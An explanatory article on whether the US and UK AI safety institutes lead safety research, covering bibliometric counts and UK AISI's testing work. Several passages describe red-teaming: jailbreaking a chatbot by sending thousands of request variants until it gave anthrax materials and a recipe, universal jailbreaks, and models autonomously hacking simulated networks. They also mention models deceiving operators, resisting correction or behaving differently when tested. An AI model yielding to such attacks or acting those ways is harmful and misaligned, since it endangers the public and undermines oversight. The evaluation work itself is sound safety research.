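# Is AI Safety Research Led by the US and UK Institutes, and What Follows for the Field?

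## What research leadership means and what a safety institute does

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Universities, AI companies and independent groups do this research, and since 2023 several governments have joined them by setting up safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

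Politicians and commentators often credit the US and UK, and their institutes, with leading the field. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the UK "a global leader in AI security research" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the UK institute as "world-leading" in a government announcement.

Claims of this kind conflate two statements that need separate evidence. The first is that the US and the UK produce more or better safety research than, for example, China or the European Union. This counts all work done inside a country, including that of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The second compares the two state institutes with companies, universities and other states' institutes. A country can lead because of its companies while its state institute adds little, and an excellent institute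 can work in a country that otherwise publishes a modest amount of safety research. The committee's summary nevertheless moves from the country to the institute in consecutive sentences, as if the standing of one settled the standing of the other.

### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend), safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop misuse), interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it arrives at its outputs) and evaluation. Capability research is meant to make models perform better. The distinction depends on purpose, which is clear enough for most alignment or safeguards work.

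Evaluation is harder to classify, because testing whether a model can hack or copy itself also measures how capable it is. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named four areas for the new institute's early tests: skills that a malicious user could turn to harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist correction.

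*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a borderline case from December 2026. UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on three OpenAI models and tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

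Figures like those can be used to advertise a model and also to settle a question about its risk. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it listed cybersecurity among the fields in which the model was state of the art and cited a score of 100% on a benchmark named ExploitBench. OpenAI also rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a goal. UK AISI said that its findings supported that rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is safety research because the institute built it to learn how much damage a model could do, and because the answer bears on what precautions the developer ought to take. A company that ran the same test to decide which training method produced the model that was better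 at hacking would be doing capability research.

Defining safety research by its purpose is a weak test because outsiders can rarely observe purposes, and a company benefits from classifying its product testing as safety work. Any count of safety papers or safety staff therefore depends on where the person counting draws the line.

### Measures of leadership

People use six measures to argue about who leads. Papers are the easiest to count, but the count excludes whatever a company or a state keeps to itself. This matters especially for institutes, because one reason the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave for founding a state body was that evaluations touching national security require very sensitive knowledge. Citations show that other researchers noticed a piece of work, but they usually come some years later. Counts of researchers and money measure inputs, and what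 they show depends heavily on the comparison chosen. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) ranks UK AISI, with roughly 100 employees, among the largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind, a comparison that excludes companies.

Access to unreleased models is a measure of research leadership specific to this field. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release, which it can do only if the developer gives it access. UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before the launch. A university group without access would have had to wait for the launch to test the model, even if it had better ideas.

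The last measure is adoption, meaning how widely others use an institute's methods. It is the hardest to count and probably the most informative, because a laboratory that adopts someone else's test has judged its quality. UK AISI's best example is Inspect, its free software for building and running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, some of them in the US.

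These measures can rank the same two countries in opposite orders. In an invented example, researchers in Northland publish 800 safety papers a year and researchers in Southland publish 200. The three companies that build the strongest models are all based in Southland, and they give its institute each new model thirty days before release. Northland's institute gets it on the same day as the public. One model has a dangerous flaw, which Southland's testers find in the second week. The company fixes it, but a confidentiality agreement keeps the details from being published. Northland's academics later write thirty papers about the repaired model, which increases Northland's lead in papers even though Southland's testers made the finding that prevented harm.

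Something close to this happened in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again share models with the British before release. The request did not affect the institute's staff, budget or published work, so UK AISI's position was unchanged from August on four or five of the six measures, although it had immediately fallen behind the Americans on access.

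Research is also only one measure of an institute's success. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan propose five criteria: influence on policy, public trust, changes in industry practice, scientific contributions and coordination between countries. An institute could do well on all but scientific contributions with hardly any original science.

### Safety, capability and standards leadership

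Safety leadership means producing the safety methods, findings and people that others rely on. Capability leadership means building the models that perform best at a given time. Standards leadership means setting the technical rules that developers follow.

Different countries can lead in AI capability and in safety research because the two require different resources. Leading in capability takes computing power, capital and engineers on a scale that few companies can afford. The Commons committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by firms with headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Safety research costs far less, and researchers can do it on other people's models if they have access to them. A country without a leading developer might therefore still claim to lead in safety, but the claim is fragile because it depends on that access.

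Researchers can test open-weight models without permission from a company or government. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run it. Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models. The committee worries, with reason, that nobody can easily control a model after such a release. Researchers still need permission to test the strongest closed models, and most of the dispute about pre-deployment testing concerns those.

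Leadership in standards depends on authority, or on a market too large for developers to ignore. A voluntary standard is a published technical rule that binds nobody until a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary, but Japan aligned its own AI guidelines for business with it. The EU gives some standards legal weight by presuming that a developer who follows a harmonised standard has met the corresponding EU law.

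Publication matters to this idea because developers who were not part of the discussions cannot follow a rule they have not read. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. The administration had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The framework may well shape what a few American companies do, but other countries' testers and standards bodies can hardly build on it.

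### What a safety institute does

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The institute's founding paper of November 2023 gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to drive foundational safety research, and to exchange information with policymakers, companies, academics and other countries.

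A year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes into a "first wave" with common traits. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their functions were research, standards and cooperation, and evaluation was part of each. The table gives the study's classification as of October 2024.

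| Jurisdiction | Body | Place in the typology | Main activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | First wave | Evaluations, research, international coordination |
| US | AI Safety Institute | First wave | Evaluations, developing and setting standards |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | First wave | Evaluations, developing standards |
| EU | AI Office | Same period, distinct type | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations |
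| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Possibly similar to the first wave | Research |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Possibly similar to the first wave | Evaluations |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Possibly a new trend, with more weight on innovation | Research and innovation, evaluations |

The institutes shared a name but differed greatly in how much research they did. Araujo and colleagues found that, of the three first-wave institutes, only the British one had by then published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had the most detailed plans. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development itself and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations. The institutes' roles in standards also differed. The US placed its institute inside the national standards agency, while Britain left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the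 Alan Turing Institute leads.

In May and June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, issued a joint British-German statement on advanced AI, and opened up more of its evaluation software. It also published RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that checks whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks. The institute counts informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments among its main tasks. In the US, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. The company Scale AI published it under a partnership with the US government's institute, so a count of achievements by organisation could credit either one.

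Most institutes cannot force anyone to do anything. The British founding paper said that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of enforcement duties was, on the whole, a strength, because it let an institute stay small, avoid political fights and hire specialists. They thought an institute's place in government still gave it some leverage, because companies that refused to cooperate risked stricter rules later. Of the bodies they surveyed, only the EU's AI Office tied its work to a regulatory process.

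They also recorded drawbacks. Critics feared that closeness to the companies would make the institutes less impartial, and press reports in April 2024 claimed that developers were not giving the British institute the access they had promised, which the institute denied. By November 2026 the Commons committee had concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers had already tabled a clause in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Unless Parliament passes the clause, UK AISI can access an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the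 events of September showed that the developer's own government may also have a say.

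## How published safety research is divided among countries

The most detailed figures by country come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In its Research Almanac, an online dashboard, the United States is well ahead in safety papers from 2019 to 2024. China is second, and the United Kingdom is fourth, slightly behind Germany. By this measure, the usual claim that the US and UK lead safety research is right only about the US.

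### How ETO finds safety papers

ETO starts with the Merged Academic Corpus, a database it compiles from five sources, with more than 280 million journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints. It uses one set of machine-learning models to identify the articles on AI, including only those published since 2010 with a title or abstract in English. It then uses another model to identify safety research among them.

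ETO's *Documentation* explains how staff built the safety model. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not, using a written definition. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these articles and agreed with staff 75% of the time. Staff then developed 83 rules, most of them matches on words, venues or dates, and used them to roughly label a larger set of articles, on which they trained the model. When they checked the model against human readers, 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research were correct, and it found 79.8% of the safety articles.

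The definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety* is deliberately broad. It includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. That covers alignment and monitoring, but also explainability, unwanted bias and robustness to inputs that are noisy, malicious or unlike the training data. A paper on helping a driverless car's cameras cope with fog counts as much as one on stopping a language model from deceiving its operators. ETO leaves out most work on privacy, philosophical argument about what fairness is, and research agendas. Papers on public policy are also less likely to qualify.

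A paper counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an organisation there. A paper with authors in London, Boston and Beijing counts once each for the UK, the US and China. The percentages are shares of all safety articles, including those for which ETO has no country, so they do not add up to 100.

### The totals for 2019 to 2024

The table lists the six countries with the most safety articles. The last column shows each country's safety articles divided by all its AI articles, which ETO counts for the same years and in the same way.

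| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety as share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 261,681 | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 459,932 | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 66,723 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 77,219 | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 186,797 | 1.2% |
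| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 44,181 | 3.4% |

The US published 4.8 times as many safety articles as the UK, which is close to the ratio of their populations, so the two countries published about the same number per person.

China has been catching up quickly, which the six-year totals don't show. If output in both countries had grown at a steady yearly rate, the US would have published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, and China would have moved ahead in 2025. The true yearly figures will differ from this rough calculation, but the American lead at the end of the period was probably much smaller than its 75% lead over the whole period.

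The Almanac can also limit its results to the most cited articles, which ETO defines as the top 10% of each year's articles by citations. For safety research, that leaves about 5,500 articles. The US has 1,643 of them (30%), China 916 (16%), the UK 313 (6%) and Germany 264 (5%), which moves the UK up to third. Most of the American lead comes from volume, since about 14% of American safety articles reach the most cited tenth, compared with about 14% of Chinese and 13% of British ones. Australia has a higher rate than all three, at 19%. American articles receive more citations on average (48, against 38 for British and 36 for Chinese articles), which suggests that a small number of very widely cited papers come disproportionately from the US.

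Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles of any organisation, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The rest of the top ten are four American universities, the Technical University of Munich, Google and Microsoft. Tsinghua leads the list for the most cited articles. No British organisation is in the top ten on either list.

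No safety institute is in the top ten, which isn't surprising. Microsoft, in tenth place, has 326 articles over six years, while the British institute is still small and existed for only the last 14 months of that period. The ranking is good evidence that universities write most of the published literature, but we can't infer much from it about the value of the institutes' work.

### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

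A country that publishes a lot about AI will publish a fair amount about safety even if few of its researchers care about it. Dividing its share of the world's safety articles by its share of all AI articles corrects for this. A result of 1 means that safety makes up the same share of the country's AI research as it does of the world's, about 3% in ETO's data. The US scores about 1.5, Germany 1.3, the UK slightly over 1 and China 0.5.

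American researchers specialise in safety to some extent, but British researchers hardly do. The British result is weaker still among the most cited articles, where the UK has 8% of those on AI but only 6% of those on safety. If Britain has an unusual strength in safety research, it does not appear in papers published up to 2024. It could have developed since then, or lie in work that never becomes a paper.

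China produces the second-largest amount of AI safety research in the world, but its ratio is low because it publishes so much other AI research. The ratio is useful for judging how a country prioritizes safety, while the number of safety papers better indicates how much research it makes available for others to use.

Both shares in the ratio have to come from the same data. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) also publishes national shares of AI research. Its *AI Index Report 2026* gives China 17.8% of AI publications in computer science in 2024, India 7.6% and the US 7.3%. HAI could not identify a country for 39.3% of publications. Dividing ETO's safety share for the US by HAI's 7.3% would give a ratio of 2.9, about twice the proper figure, mainly because the two organisations define and match papers differently.

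In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) splits the credit for each paper among its authors' countries instead of counting it as a whole paper for each. By this method, China has nearly 36% of AI publications in 2025, while the US and the EU together have less than 25%. Estimates of China's share range from 18% to 36%, depending on the year and the method, but China ranks first in all of them.

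### Why ETO's earlier figures are not comparable

ETO has published three sets of figures on AI safety research. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023.

| Period | Safety articles | US share | China share | US share of most cited | China share of most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
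| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Much of the apparent halving of the American share in the table over two years is an artefact. The 2018–2023 data contain about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), but the 2019–2024 data contain only 11,829. The later period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was growing, so the total should have risen. ETO must have changed how it identifies either safety articles or American authors.

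ETO has revised its data. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the latest figures use more accurate information on authors' affiliations, and its documentation lists new data sources and a new model, added in August 2025, for matching authors to organisations. Growth rates within one release are therefore safer to use than changes between releases. Those growth rates also show the American share falling, because US output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten, but they cannot confirm a drop from 40% to 21%.

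The older releases also include a figure for Europe, whose authors contributed to 18% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023, compared with 12% for China. A country-by-country ranking does not show Europe's combined share.

### Which countries the errors favour

ETO relies on English titles and abstracts, which lowers its count for China. It also warns that its coverage of Chinese work has worsened because it has lost access to many journals based in China. China would match the US for 2019 to 2024 only if ETO had missed about 5,000 Chinese safety papers. That is a large number, but nobody can rule it out from this database. The ratio of safety papers to AI papers is less affected, because the missing journals lower both counts.

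The corpus has no author data for 21% of its articles and no country for 28% of its organisations, so every country's share is too low. The ranking is still correct if these gaps are spread evenly across countries, but if they fall mainly on one country's journals or preprints, that country ranks lower than it should.

Counting a paper in full for every country with an author on it favors countries whose researchers often collaborate abroad, such as the UK. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) compared three decades of collaboration and citation links with what chance would produce. They found that the US and China form separate poles, and that the UK and Germany have integrated only with the US. Many papers counted for the UK are therefore also counted for the US.

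*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way papers are counted can change how countries rank. Of the 692 publications on bias in AI that it studied, 79 had British authors and 60 had Chinese authors. At least 29 of the British papers had American co-authors. Counting only the first author, who has usually done most of the work, put China ahead of the UK by 51 papers to 47.

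Company research, by contrast, can make the British figure too low. ETO's software is designed to merge names such as "Google" and "Google UK" into one organisation and assign it one country, so a safety paper from a London office can be counted as American.

The safety model's errors probably favour the countries that publish the most AI research overall. Roughly 27% of the articles it marks as safety research are about something else, which would be about 15,000 of the 56,000. If those errors were spread in proportion to each country's AI output, they would account for about 3,800 of China's 6,772 safety articles and 2,100 of the 11,829 American ones. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because most of the wrongly included papers will be ones that resemble safety research. It could still offset part of what China loses through the language rule.

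Counting research on fairness as safety research raises the US and UK shares. Shrestha and colleagues found American authors on 389 of their 692 papers, or 56%, far above the American share of safety research in the Almanac. The US contributed 55.4% of general work on fairness and reducing bias, the UK 9.5% and China 1.5%. Including robustness may raise other countries' shares. In ETO's figures for autonomy, which covers self-driving technology and systems of cooperating machines, China is marginally ahead of the US, and German industry is strong in this area. Robert Bosch, a German supplier of car parts, ranks eighth among companies for safety articles, with 93. Baidu ranks tenth with 76, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten.

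That ranking also depends on what companies choose to submit to journals and conferences. The corpus excludes confidential research and misses much of what companies publish as blog posts or reports, which lowers the American figure most. It also lowers the British figure, because the UK institute does some of its testing on confidential models. ETO warns that indexing delays may leave the latest two years of data seriously incomplete for every country, which understates the shares of fast-growing producers such as China and India, and of institutes that did not exist before the end of 2023.

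Nobody has measured all these errors well enough to add them up, but the American lead over the UK is far too large to be due to them. Germany's lead over the UK is only 117 articles, too few to show that Germany publishes more when the classifier is this imprecise.

### More recent and narrower counts

Stanford HAI also counts papers on "responsible AI" at six major AI conferences, using keywords for safety and security, fairness, transparency and privacy. For 2025, it counted 812 papers from China, 394 from the US, 112 from Singapore and 103 from the UK. For 2024, it counted 322 from China and 788 from the US.

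The number of responsible AI papers at these conferences rose by 19% between the two years, from 1,278 to 1,521, while the American count fell by exactly half. A country's output rarely halves in a year, so the fall probably reflects a change in the affiliation data as well as any change in research priorities. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. The direction also fits ETO's growth rates, at which China would overtake the US at about this time. China may well now publish more safety papers than the US each year, if fairness and privacy count as safety, but it is doubtful that it publishes twice as many. The US still has the most papers over the full period from 2019 to 2025.

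Two studies from 2026 use a definition closer to what safety institutes work on. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Silva counted a paper as safety research only if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put bias and discrimination under ethics. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, so counting both as safety research would have almost tripled the size of the field. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

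Silva chose the narrow definition in order to criticise it. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and Silva argues that a field which claims to protect everyone has defined harm to Black people as outside its subject. The dispute over the definition predates this study. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which covered ETO's first release, reported that widening the term to include problems such as bias had drawn both criticism and praise. Anyone who cites a ranking of countries by safety papers therefore relies on a disputed definition of safety, knowingly or not.

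Silva classified papers from their titles and abstracts, which do not show where the authors work. The other study, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, comes closer to showing where the research is done. It found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 at three leading conferences from 2019 to 2026, and searched the texts for a list of known safety organisations and funders. MATS, a fellowship programme based in Berkeley, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, with 42. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

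These figures are consistent with American and British strength in the narrower field, but they do not establish it. The study used a list of organisations chosen in advance, and only about 600 of the papers had any link to an organisation or funder on that list. Most of the field's recent growth has come from researchers with no such link, and the study does not give their countries. Neither study provides a basis for ranking countries by safety research in this narrow sense.

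Both also found few papers on the work that safety institutes were set up to do. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 11 were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities and 13 about auditing or testing by outsiders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 55 on dangerous capabilities, compared with 657 on interpretability. It left out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which it describes as a large part of safety work.

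## The UK AI Security Institute

### Origins, leadership and money

A New York Times article from May 2026, republished by The Star, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. He turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the institute in November 2023. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not an independent agency.

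In May 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, previously the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security. The taskforce is part of the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), so Leung now works close to Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister during the year.

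Published figures for the institute's size differ because they count different people. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, while the institute's site lists "over 100 technical staff", which excludes policy and operations staff. The total must be above 100, but neither figure shows by how much.

The New York Times also reported £360 million in government funding, without saying how many years it covers. The sum presumably covers several years and much besides salaries, such as computing and grants, because it cannot be an annual staff budget. Employees other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, so £360 million would pay 100 people the maximum salary for almost 25 years.

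On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*. If all of that is new money, the total is £480 million. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives a larger figure, £500 million from the Budget, but that money also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The £120 million may be part of the £500 million, so adding the two could double-count it.

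The New York Times compared the £360 million, about $480 million, with the roughly $10 million that the US institute would receive in 2026. This compares a total with a single year's funding, but the British institute is still much better funded on any plausible reading. Even spread over ten years, its money would come to $48 million a year, nearly five times the American figure.

### How the institute tests a model

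The institute needs a developer's consent to test a closed model. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind and broader memoranda of understanding between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. Such memoranda are statements of intent, and the institute has no legal power to enforce them.

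The developer then gives the institute access to the model, if possible before release. Testers measuring what the model can do may want its safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide the underlying ability, but they need the safeguards on when testing how well those work.

The simplest tests are sets of questions or hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. In longer tasks, a model might write a laboratory protocol or act by itself inside a simulated network. The institute also runs studies in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Staff usually repeat each automated task ten times because the same model can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next.

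Staff test safeguards by red-teaming, which means acting as attackers. In one session the New York Times watched, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations on the request, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

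The institute next sends its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. Beaumont wrote that biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests). The resulting fixes are probably the institute's most direct contribution to safety, but outsiders can rarely see what a company changed or whether the change lasted.

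Publishing is the last step, and the institute does not publish everything. It keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, and shares some research only with certain government agencies and companies. It can also publish after a model is on sale, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, reporting its results on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after the launch. Pre-deployment testing can therefore alert a developer to a risk before launch while others remain unaware of it.

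Developers hold back information too. According to The Star, they do not tell the institute's researchers how the leading models are trained. This makes some results hard to interpret. A model might behave well in a test because its training made it safer, or because the training material included something very like the test. Knowing how a model was trained would also help to settle another question the institute studies, whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

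### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

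The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute grades these challenges by difficulty. On the harder ones, it averaged results over five runs per model, each of up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

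Each of those challenges tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack links many steps across several machines. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

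The model's three successes in ten attempts show that it can complete the task, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The rate also depends on how much computing the tester allows. The institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress up to that limit.

The network was also an easy target in some respects, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody had given it network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its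 skill with industrial equipment.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos solved The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally good versions would differ by that much nearly one time in five by chance. Success on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved, is better evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones, three times in ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this to mean that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

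### Zero Energy, December 2026

The April report ended with a plan to build harder networks, because a test without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Zero Energy was the hardest network that followed. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted weakness, and it follows many of the practices that defenders of real networks would use.

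Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were little more than a third of those for both time and cost.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
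| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small samples matter less here than they did in April, because a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts is unlikely to have a true success rate below about 74%. The models' methods are just as informative as their success rate. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. A model that only ran well-known hacking programs would be easier to defend against, because defenders know those programs too.

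The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives reasons for caution about its results. The models' safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network during the runs. The institute had said in April that it would test models against active monitoring and real-time incident response, but the Zero Energy tests included neither. It had also tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the results cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google at hacking.

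OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity at launch, and the institute reached the same view from its own experiment. Its agreement is useful because a company has commercial reasons to play down a danger or exaggerate a model's power, and the institute is a government body with no product to sell.

The result also means that the institute has to keep building new tests, because a test that the strongest models always pass can't show which of them is more dangerous or how fast they are improving. The network took five months to build, whereas twelve runs at around the median price cost about $2,000 in model usage. The Astra models beat it on first use, and De Zoete wrote on X that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

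### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 to track how quickly the field is moving, which reports on single models do not show. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

Its main finding is that models improved quickly in every area the institute tested. In late 2023 the best models succeeded in under 5% of attempts at software tasks that take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded in more than 40%. In cybersecurity, they completed half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

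The estimate of an eight-month doubling time soon looked cautious. In mid-2025, models could finish cyber tasks of a little over an hour about half the time. At that rate of doubling, they would have reached 20-hour tasks around 2028. Mythos Preview completed a 20-hour attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and its later version did so in six. The attack was on one simulated network rather than a whole suite of tasks, and the institute had called eight months an upper bound. Even so, the comparison suggests that progress in hacking was faster than the main trend in the report.

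The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology and gave them to experts with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models scored about 60% higher than the experts in biology, which works out to roughly 61%.

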